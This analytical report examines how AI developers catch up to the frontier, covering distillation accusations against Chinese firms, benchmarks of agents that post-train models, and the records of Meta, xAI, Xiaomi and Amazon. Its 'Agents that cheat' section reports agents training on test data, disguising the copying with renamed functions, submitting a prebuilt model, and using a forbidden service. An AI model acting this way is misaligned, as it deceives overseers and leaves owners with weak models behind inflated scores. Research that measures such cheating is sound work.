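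Not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers to the customers. It says they kept at least some of these exchanges for training. It also says that most of Zhipu's exchanges in one ten-day period were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected.

Some of the alleged uses go beyond copying answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks, solve them and judge other models' answers. If so, a strong teacher model can also replace some of the experts and engineers a follower would otherwise have to hire.

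Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It says Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Both claims are plausible and would matter a great deal here, but Anthropic gives no measurements for them. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting China's access to chips.

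On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claim that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

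The advisory's timeline is hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but they came out in August and September of that year. They cannot have contributed to the R1 that DeepSeek released in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case the advisory is not evidence of how the company first caught up with o1.

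### The replies, and what nobody has measured

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* claim of one such case, in which Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

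Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method. The dispute is about whether a company may use it on a rival's closed model without permission. Permission matters for law and trade, but a student model learns the same things from a teacher model's answers whether or not the teacher's owner consented.

The accused companies have said very little. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not answered a request from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* about the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

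None of these figures measure how much distillation contributed to any company's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much a company might have collected, but not how much it kept, what it trained on, or how good its model would have been without them. To find out, a company would have to train a model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and compare the results across many tasks. Only the accused companies could do this with their models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

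The next year may provide some indirect evidence. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. If the claim is right and Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, distillation from Claude was probably less important than the American agencies think. A slowdown would suggest the opposite, although a chip shortage could also cause one.

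### How far copying can take a follower

A student that only imitates its teacher will usually end up somewhat worse. Training it on only the teacher's best answers can help a little. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but it solves 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, so a follower that keeps only correct answers can train its student on some problems that R1 usually gets wrong. But the follower gets nothing from problems that R1 never solves, and where software cannot check the answers, it may not know which to keep. DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL.

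Copying is therefore of limited use to a developer trying to take the lead, since it has no better model to copy. Epoch AI notes that catching up can make overtaking easier later, but the follower would then have to find something new itself.

A follower aiming at a fixed level faces this limit only until another developer passes that level. It can make up for what a student loses by choosing a teacher somewhat more capable than it needs. If the teacher is closed, the follower depends on a company that can see and refuse its requests, which is a serious problem for a group that has to stay hidden. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. A group that runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips doesn't depend on such a company, so a group that has to stay hidden may have to wait until an open-weight model reaches roughly the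 level it wants.

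## AI agents that do machine learning engineering

A follower that starts from someone else's model still has to prepare data, write training scripts, work out why a run failed and test the result. AI agents can now do some of this work, so they may offer a way around the shortage of skilled people.

Agents can remove that barrier only if they can do the engineering, organisations outside the leading laboratories can use them, and many people can do whatever work still needs a person. If any of these conditions is not met, the few hundred people who can lead a large training run will stay hard to replace.

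### How PostTrainBench works

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out post-training on their own, provides the most direct public evidence on the engineering. It gave each agent a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or settings.

The four base models are two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Google's Gemma 3, and they have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), calling software functions correctly (BFCL), creative writing (part of Arena-Hard) and health advice (an easier part of HealthBench). That makes 28 combinations of model and test.

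In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma's score on HumanEval. It first tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and it got none right. The agent then searched the web for training data and wrote a script that filtered out the test's own problems. Its first training job used 203,178 examples and would have taken nearly 15 hours, so it timed out 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a run, fetched a missing configuration file and got a score of 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost \$4.62 for Claude, plus up to \$30 for the chip. An experienced engineer would probably have seen early on that the first training job could not finish in time, but the agent recovered from the mistake without help.

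The rules forbid agents to train on the test's questions or answers, change the testing script, or fine-tune or submit any model other than the one supplied. After each run, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether the first cheated. If the reviewer finds cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

To combine the results, Rank and colleagues average each test over the four base models and then take a weighted average over the seven tests. If the untrained models average $b_i$ on test $i$, and the versions that their developers post-trained average $t_i$, the weight of that test is proportional to

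$$\frac{1}{t_i - b_i}$$

Tests on which normal post-training gains little therefore count for more. AIME and GPQA together make up 45% of the total, and function calling makes up 7%. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the plain average of the shares it closes on each test:

$$\frac{S-B}{T-B} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i-b_i}{t_i-b_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's score on test $i$, and $S$, $B$ and $T$ are the weighted averages for the agent, the untrained models and the developers' own versions.

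### From 9.9% to 39.0%

The developers' own versions average 51.1%, and the untrained models average 7.5% when tested without examples (zero-shot). With a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot), the untrained models average 18.1%. The share of the gap that agents have closed depends a lot on which baseline one uses:

| Agent | Score | Gap closed from 7.5% | Gap closed from 18.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
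| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 5% | −25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% | 55% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% | 63% |

The baselines differ because the standard test asks most questions in a chat format that base models have not learned to follow. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the untrained models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Putting a few examples in the prompt shows them what an answer should look like, which raises their average score by more than ten points without any training. The models that Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained scored lower than untrained models given these examples. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because their models had to take most of the tests without examples.

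Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting close to 50% would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning (RL) or new methods. If 30% is the starting point, GPT-5.6 Sol has closed 29% of the remaining gap and TrainExplorer 43%.

The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the original version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol's comes from version 1.1, which the benchmark's team released in July 2026 to make cheating harder. Two agents scored about the same on both versions (GPT-5.4 went from 20.2% to 19.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 21.6% to 22.0%), so the new version does not explain the rise. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* already reports 27.9% for the best agent.

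*TrainExplorer* (2026), from a team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, describes software that organises several copies of a model into a small research group. One copy reads summaries of more than 300 papers and picks training methods that might suit the task. Another proposes an experiment, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth interprets the result. Each experiment changes only one part of the process, so the group can tell which change helped. The underlying model is Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The same model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary tool for coding agents.

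There are reasons to be cautious about the 39.0%. The team picked each final model by its highest test score during the search, which favours lucky results, although it then tested that model three more times. On AIME, which has only 30 questions, TrainExplorer's best score during one search rose from 13.3% to 33.3% in the last five hours. The highest final average for any of the four base models was 26.7%. These figures may come from different runs, but the best of many noisy scores would be expected to fall on retesting. The paper also describes no check for cheating. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 2.8 points, while repeated runs of a single agent in the original benchmark had standard deviations of up to 4.5 points.

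### Narrow targets and small models

The average hides large differences between the tests:

| Test | Untrained, zero-shot | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 11.4% | 29.2% | 35% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 34.7% | 70.2% | 49% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 30.9% | 43.3% | 63% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 59.0% | 71.5% | 79% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 84% |
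| GSM8K | 20.4% | 78.5% | 87.0% | 87% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 108% |

Agents are best at training models for tasks where a correct answer has a fixed form, and worst at training them for hard mathematics, where a model has to learn to reason at length. On function calling, they sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google was training its model to do many things, while the agent only had to train for one. An agent that closed the whole gap with the developers on all seven tests would have produced a separate specialist model for each test rather than a good general assistant.

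This matters less if the follower wants only one dangerous skill, because the model doesn't also need to be polite or good at translation. The follower still needs a test that measures the skill, because the agents in PostTrainBench improved their models by testing them repeatedly.

The small size of the models is a more serious limit. Agents in PostTrainBench don't have to keep thousands of chips working together, or decide from small experiments what will work in a run costing millions. They also do no pre-training. Rank and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark that comes closer, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a model like GPT-2. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had found. That result is from 2025, and today's agents would probably do better, but the model in that benchmark is still very small.

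### Agents that cheat

In an extended round of testing, the judge found 23 likely cases of cheating by five agents. Twelve were in the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best agent. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one of the Qwen models and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, but did so after struggling for several hours. Some cases may have been honest mistakes. For example, the function-calling questions are in a public file labelled "train".

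A judge can miss cheating, so some of the published scores may be too high. If an agent trains on the test data, its owner gets a weak model with a high score, and an inexperienced owner may not notice. The problem persists in better models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose Opus 4.6 for their experiments in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* because three newer Claude models either gave erratic results or trained on test data.

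### What the leading companies report

The evidence on larger models comes mostly from companies describing their own work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

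Each of these figures needs interpretation. A company can have AI write most of its code while a few people make most of the decisions about what to write. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

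Independent measurements don't help much here. In June, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but said its figures were not robust.

Even if the companies' figures are accurate, they come from agents working among some of the world's best engineers, with tested software and years of records from earlier training runs. A newcomer could rent the same agents without having any of these advantages. Agents can clearly do much of the routine engineering, but it is much less certain that they could enable an inexperienced organisation to complete a large training run.

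### Whether outsiders can use such agents

Anyone can pay for access to many of the agents in PostTrainBench, but the companies that sell access can watch for misuse and close accounts. Open-weight agents can be run without this oversight, and they now score nearly as well as closed ones. In ordinary coding tools, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each score about 32%, above GPT-5.5's 27.2% and below GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2%.

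Much of the difference between agents comes from the software around the model, which is easy to copy once released. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's tool and 7.7% in OpenCode, a free alternative. The open model GLM-4.7 scored 7.5% in OpenCode, no better than doing nothing. But *ANDES* (2026), which describes a tool that helps agents generate training data, reports a score of 33.4%. TrainExplorer's comparison lists GLM-4.7 as the model behind that score. Some of the gain may come from the model that generated the data.

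A follower may not even need a large model for its agent. In June, *AutoTrainess* (2026), a paper on another set of tools for these agents, called the performance of smaller models such as a 35-billion-parameter Qwen "subpar". Five months later, several of the same researchers got a similar Qwen model to do post-training. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used software to turn research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks in post-training. They had stronger models attempt the tasks, kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and improved its model, and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen on them.

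Fine-tuning raised the Qwen agent's PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%. Under the same conditions, GLM-5.2 scored 29.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%. The Qwen agent completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations before fine-tuning, and in all 28 afterwards. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 70 gigabytes, so it could just about fit on one H100. Gao and colleagues have published the data and code.

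Their conditions differed from the official ones in two main ways. They ran the benchmark on a weaker chip than it requires, but they also pre-downloaded the datasets that other agents had used in published runs, which saved the agents being tested some of the work of finding good data. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as it had officially, so the two changes may roughly cancel out. The practice tasks closely resemble PostTrainBench, so a model trained on them might do worse at other kinds of engineering.

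In the same experiment, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. In 10 of its 28 runs, it trained the small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), which the rules allow if the larger model runs locally. Its score therefore partly measures how useful distillation is.

### What is left for people

Lim and colleagues studied 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see what agents do when their first plan fails. They separated strategy (the training method, the source of the data and the order of stages) from all other work, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings. Agents were good at this other work once they had started, although in about a third of the runs they never trained a model. But they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). Whatever the test, Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, and OpenAI's Codex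 usually trained only a small set of added ones.

The team then gave an agent a journal, a library of advice on training, and a second agent to review its work. These greatly improved its execution. On three tests with the smallest base model, the agent closed 75% of the gap to Alibaba's own version, compared with 49% without the extra help. It accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details, such as settings and output format, but rejected all 21 suggestions to change strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote a script for RL but never ran it.

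When a person intervened partway through with a single instruction to switch strategy, the agent scored up to 17.4 points higher than an identical copy that carried on alone. This is evidence that human judgement still matters, but not that such judgement is rare. DeepSeek's account of R1 shows that reinforcement learning can come after fine-tuning, so a competent student could probably give the instruction at this scale.

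Software can also supply some of this judgement. TrainExplorer changed strategy between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code by the same measure. On the smallest base model, removing the planning step that draws on published papers cut TrainExplorer's score from 37.8% to 32.5%. The papers record what other people learned by experiment, so this step helps most when a team is following earlier work, because a team trying something new has no such papers to consult.

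Kirgis and colleagues tested that harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and the authors may have been strict judges of work that competed with their own. Still, the results fit with Lim and colleagues' findings. In both studies, the agents were much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones were worth doing.

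A follower can copy many such decisions, but it still needs somebody to choose the goal, write tests that measure it, and notice when an agent has cheated. Many engineers could learn to do this for a small model. In a large training run, a wrong decision can waste millions of dollars of compute, and nobody has shown publicly that an agent and an ordinary engineer can replace someone experienced in leading such runs.

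### Whether agents help followers or leaders more

Agents might lower the skill a follower needs, or they might widen the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI argues for the second, because the companies with the most compute can run more copies of the best agents on their own research. Those companies could then pull further ahead even if their advantage in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders can also use their newest agents before anyone else, or never release them.

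However, more compute does not automatically make today's agents much better. Opus 4.5's scores on PostTrainBench stopped improving after about five hours. In one of Lim and colleagues' experiments, the last 11 million tokens that an agent used on GSM8K raised the score by only 2.1 points. TrainExplorer, which changes its approach as it works, kept improving in the second half of its ten hours. If the leaders' agents got better at changing their approach, extra experiments would help more and the leaders' advantage would grow.

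Both outcomes could also happen together. Suppose that without agents, a leader would reach some dangerous level in January 2028 and a follower would reach it two years later, in January 2030. If agents bring the leader's date forward by a year and halve the follower's delay, the leader gets there in January 2027 and the follower in January 2028. By then the leader may be further ahead than it would have been without agents, but the follower still has the dangerous system two years sooner, and governments have one year between the two dates to prepare, instead of two. The length of the delay depends on how much agents speed up the follower, while faster progress by the leader mainly makes the delay start earlier.

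Agents probably help some followers much more than others. A large company that already employs good engineers saves some time and money. An organisation with chips but no post-training engineers gains more, especially if it wants to adapt an open-weight model to one measurable task. For small models, agents may already remove most of the delay caused by a lack of engineers. A group that has to stay hidden could gain the most, because it can download an agent without having to advertise for engineers. However, it would also have the fewest people able to catch the agent's mistakes.

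For pre-training a large model from scratch, the public evidence supports only a modest reduction in the one- to four-year delay that a shortage of run leaders might cause. That could change quickly. The best PostTrainBench scores rose from below the few-shot baseline to well above it in about a year, and the agents that the leading companies use internally may be better than any in these comparisons.

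## What happened to organisations that had the compute

A rich organisation can work on all the barriers at once by buying chips, hiring people who have led large training runs, commissioning data and having AI agents write much of the code. A newcomer with these resources should reach the frontier soon after its chips start running if compute were enough, but should fail however many chips it has if the other barriers were high. Meta, xAI, Xiaomi and Amazon have all tried to reach the frontier, with very different results.

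They are easiest to compare on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis, the firm that produces the index, keeps revising it, so scores from different versions don't match. Cole (2026), in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With 61 on AI Index*, reports a score of 61 for xAI's Grok 4.6 in August. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports 44 for the same model in September, under a newer version of the index.

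### Meta's second attempt

Meta had about as much compute as anyone when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it was training the models on more than 100,000 H100 chips. Meta's model card lists 2.38 million chip-hours for the final training of Maverick, the larger of the two released models, or about a day on a cluster of that size. That figure excludes experiments and the training of Maverick's teacher, a much bigger model called Behemoth that Meta never released, but a shortage of chips can hardly explain what happened next.

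Llama 4 disappointed people. Maverick and the smaller Scout scored only 18 and 13 on the index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta was also accused of manipulating benchmarks. It had entered LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, with a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, and the version it released did much worse there. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta executive who denied a more serious charge, that the company had trained on test questions.

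Meta then started again, paying \$14.3 billion for 49% of the data supplier Scale AI and making Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) recounts that Zuckerberg announced a new unit under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025. Meta also made its nine-figure offers to researchers around this time. On 7 April 2026, the day before Meta released Muse Spark, Epoch AI wrote that the results of the hiring spree were still to come.

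It scored 52 on the index, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It was much weaker on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional tasks, where it scored 1,427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so the expected share of comparisons that Muse Spark would win against GPT-5.4 is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1676-1427)/400}} \approx 0.19$$

A model can therefore rank fourth on a broad index and still lose four times out of five on agent-like tasks.

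Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives some idea of what the company had been missing. Over nine months, Meta changed the model's architecture, optimisation and choice of pre-training data. It then trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a curve to their results, and estimated from the curve that matching Maverick would take less than a tenth of the compute the old recipe had needed. Meta also collected health data with help from more than 1,000 physicians and built a new system for large-scale reinforcement learning.

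The tenfold gain may not be enough to explain Meta's recovery. Epoch AI's best guess is that the whole field improves about tenfold a year, and a year had passed since Llama 4, so the gain might only have kept Meta from falling further behind. Meta also says the new recipe is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. But closed rivals don't release their base models, so this is probably weak evidence of how Meta compares with OpenAI or Anthropic. The company has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from post-training.

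Meta probably lacked mainly a good recipe and people who could develop one and make the decisions in a large run. It went from a new laboratory to fourth place in a little over nine months. Coding and long agent tasks took longer, and Meta admitted in April that it was behind on both. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* claims major gains in coding and in using tools and computers for a new version released on 9 July. Nine months is probably close to the minimum, because Meta already had the chips, thousands of engineers and years of experience training large models.

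### How xAI reached the front and fell behind

xAI did start from nothing. Jon Peddie Research dates the company's founding to March 2023, while Fortune (2024) gives July, when Elon Musk announced it. Its founding team had experience at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories, so it had skilled people from the first day. It released Grok-2 in August 2024, and in September it switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it had built in 122 days.

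Grok 3 followed in February 2025. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI pre-trained it with at least ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and by then the cluster had 200,000 chips. Grok 3 was close to the best models of its time. xAI released it 19 to 23 months after the company was founded, depending on which founding date one uses, and less than six months after Colossus started running. Grok 4 briefly led the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025.

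So a lack of compute may have held xAI back for most of this time. Its staff trained smaller models on fewer chips while they waited for the cluster, and they were ready to use it when it was finished. This is good evidence that a company with enough money can deal with several barriers at once.

xAI may also have used compute to make up for worse training methods. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, meaning that their training compute should have produced better models. Nobody outside xAI knows how inefficient they were, but the company could afford the extra chips, so it didn't have to wait for compute to get cheaper.

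Extra compute helped less with coding. By early 2026, xAI had raised \$42.7 billion and had about 4,600 employees (Zou, Contrary Research). But in March, Musk said that the company had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt from the foundations. Only two of his co-founders remained, and six had left since January (The Decoder, *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*). He told a conference that Grok was behind in coding (PYMNTS, *Musk Touts xAI Rebuild as Founders Leave*, 2026), and he hired two senior people from the code editor company Cursor.

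Cursor then helped to train Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026. It could offer programmers who had trained coding models, and probably records of how its users worked. According to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, the training used tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and involved careful filtering and scoring of the data. If Cole's figures are right, Grok 4.6 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the index in August, five months after Musk admitted the problem.

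The same month, SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor for \$60 billion in shares, more than xAI had raised in total. The price also covered a large business with paying customers, so we can infer little from it about what the missing know-how and data were worth by themselves. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account from The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind". If he was right, xAI was still behind in coding products after matching one rival on a broad index.

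Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gave a simpler explanation in June, calling xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left (TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026)). The departures surely hurt, but Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came out within two months of his remark. Later staff had evidently learned enough, or brought enough knowledge with them, to train strong models without most of the founders.

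### A phone maker with a team of about 100

Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars. In September 2026 its MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Franzen reports that it scored 46, level with xAI's new Grok 4.7 and five points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is from Google's cheaper and faster line. The best closed models were still ahead of MiMo.

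Luo Fuli, who left DeepSeek to run Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory, had worked on R1, according to heise online's *Xiaomi's new AI model*. She announced her move in November 2025, and ten months later Xiaomi led the open-weight ranking. She may have brought DeepSeek's recipe with her, but the timing alone doesn't show that she did or that the recipe explains Xiaomi's lead.

Xiaomi had already got further than that story suggests. It released its first MiMo model in April 2025, with 7 billion parameters and about 25 trillion tokens of pre-training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took around $10^{24}$ FLOP, about as much as the larger Olmo 3 base model. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, only weeks after Luo's announcement. She may have started work before announcing her move, but an existing team must have done much of the preparation.

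The next two models came quickly. MiMo-V2-Pro appeared in March 2026. The Decoder reports that it still trailed Claude Opus 4.6 on general agent tasks, although Xiaomi's new models matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's in some other areas. MiMo-V2.5-Pro followed that spring. According to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, Luo leads a team of about 100, and the model has 1.02 trillion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and trained on 27 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly

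$$6 \times 42 \times 10^9 \times 27 \times 10^{12} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which needed about half as many operations. If Xiaomi was equally efficient, its final run would have taken nearly 6 million chip-hours, or about \$12 million at \$2 an hour. Experiments would have cost several times more, but a large company could easily afford that too.

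Xiaomi probably has far more money available than it needed for this run. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, committed \$8.7 billion to AI over three years, according to Chatly, a company that sells access to AI models. The number of chips Xiaomi owns or rents is not public.

The missing input seems to have been experienced people to lead larger runs and post-training, and Xiaomi hired at least one. But it may also have succeeded because by 2026 it could read DeepSeek's papers and study other developers' open-weight models. Anthropic has also accused Xiaomi of collecting over 400,000 exchanges with Claude, which at 10,000 tokens each would be about as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Xiaomi's success therefore doesn't show how far a newcomer would get if others stopped publishing papers and releasing models.

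It also helps other followers less than a complete open recipe would. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry for V2-Flash notes that the weights are open but that Xiaomi describes the training data only in general terms. Anyone can build on the model, but a company that wanted to repeat the training would have to work out for itself what data to use.

### Amazon had chips and still lagged

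Of the large companies that stayed behind, Amazon is the best test of whether compute is enough. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft restricted Microsoft's own work on the most advanced systems until October 2025. Apple could have afforded a huge cluster but bought far fewer chips. Mistral has strong researchers but much less compute than the leaders.

Amazon spent more than \$100 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and it designs its own AI chips. It announced Titan, its first large language models for customers, in April 2023, and a new family, Nova, in December 2024. It had also hired the founders and many of the staff of Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. Nova 2 came out in December 2025, but Amazon's rivals still had clearly stronger models. Meta's new laboratory overtook Amazon in its first ten months. Its model Muse Spark came fourth on the index in April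 2026, and none of the three models above it was Amazon's.

A company can own a lot of compute without giving its researchers enough of it. Mihail Eric, who worked on Amazon's Alexa assistant from 2019 to 2021, later wrote that getting internal data could take weeks and that many experiments had to run on very limited hardware. He also described separate teams working on the same problems. This is one former employee's account of a period before ChatGPT, and things may have improved since. An estimate of how much compute Amazon owns would not show how much its researchers could use.

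Amazon also had less reason than xAI to build the best model itself, because it could profit from a frontier model without training one. It had committed \$8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it earns money by selling Anthropic computing. In October 2025 it opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own chips for Anthropic's use. The version of Alexa that Amazon launched in 2025 runs partly on Anthropic's model, Claude.

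The company seems to have noticed a problem, because in December 2025 it reorganised its AI work, combined it with chip design and put a new executive in charge. But it's hard to say what it lacked. It might have been experienced leaders, a good recipe, internal access to chips or the will to compete. The case is decent evidence that money and compute alone are not enough, but weak evidence that any particular barrier would have stopped a company that tried harder.

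### How long a rich newcomer needs

The dates allow a rough comparison, although each company started from a different position:

| Organisation | Starting point | Near-frontier result | Months | Input it seems to have lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | New laboratory, June 2025 | Fourth on the index, April 2026 | 9–10 | Recipe and people to lead the rebuild |
| xAI | Founding, March or July 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19–23 | Compute at first, then coding data and know-how |
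| Xiaomi | First MiMo model, April 2025 | Top open-weight model, September 2026 | 17 | Experienced leaders |
| Amazon | Titan, April 2023 | None by April 2026 | Over 36 | Unclear |

Xiaomi's 17 months exclude the time it spent on its first model, so the true figure is longer. But these companies were trying to match models that kept improving. xAI released Grok-2, which was already stronger than the original GPT-4, 13 to 17 months after its founding, so a company aiming only for GPT-4's level would have finished at least half a year before Grok 3.

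These times are shorter than the separate barriers might suggest. For a well-funded organisation that can recruit, the earlier estimates were about a year to find someone to lead a large run, up to a year for trade secrets, a few months for data and 6 to 12 months for environments, which could add up to three years or more. Meta, xAI and Xiaomi took between nine months and about two years, even though that includes the training runs and, for xAI, building a data centre. The delays must have overlapped a great deal, which makes sense because one experienced recruit can bring know-how, parts of a recipe and a good idea of which data to buy.

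For a rich newcomer that can hire openly, one to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the combined delay between starting a serious effort and reaching the frontier. The delay for a fixed level of capability should be somewhat shorter, and it should shrink as more people gain experience and more recipes become public. But some rich companies, such as Amazon, take much longer, so this estimate applies only to organisations that succeed.

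The sample probably makes success look easier than it is. Muse Spark and MiMo got a lot of attention because they did well, but a company that trained a mediocre model and quietly cancelled it might never announce anything. Suppose four such companies had each spent three years without getting close to the front. Then five of eight newcomers, counting Amazon, would have failed within three years, and the typical wait would be longer than that of any successful newcomer in the table. Nobody knows how many hidden failures there are, and the number could be zero or far more than four.

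Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argues that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and similar start-ups with famous founders have talent and billions of dollars, but will struggle against larger rivals with far more compute. If so, they are further evidence that compute still matters at the frontier. But some of them are not trying to build a general chatbot. A company that publishes no model could also be failing or just keeping its work private, so the lack of a published model isn't evidence for either side.

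A company that wants good publicity can also choose training data to suit the tests on a well-known index. It could then reach a high score before it has a similarly capable system, and Muse Spark's much weaker result on office tasks is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A general index also doesn't show when each company reached a particular dangerous capability, which anyone worried about that capability would need to know.

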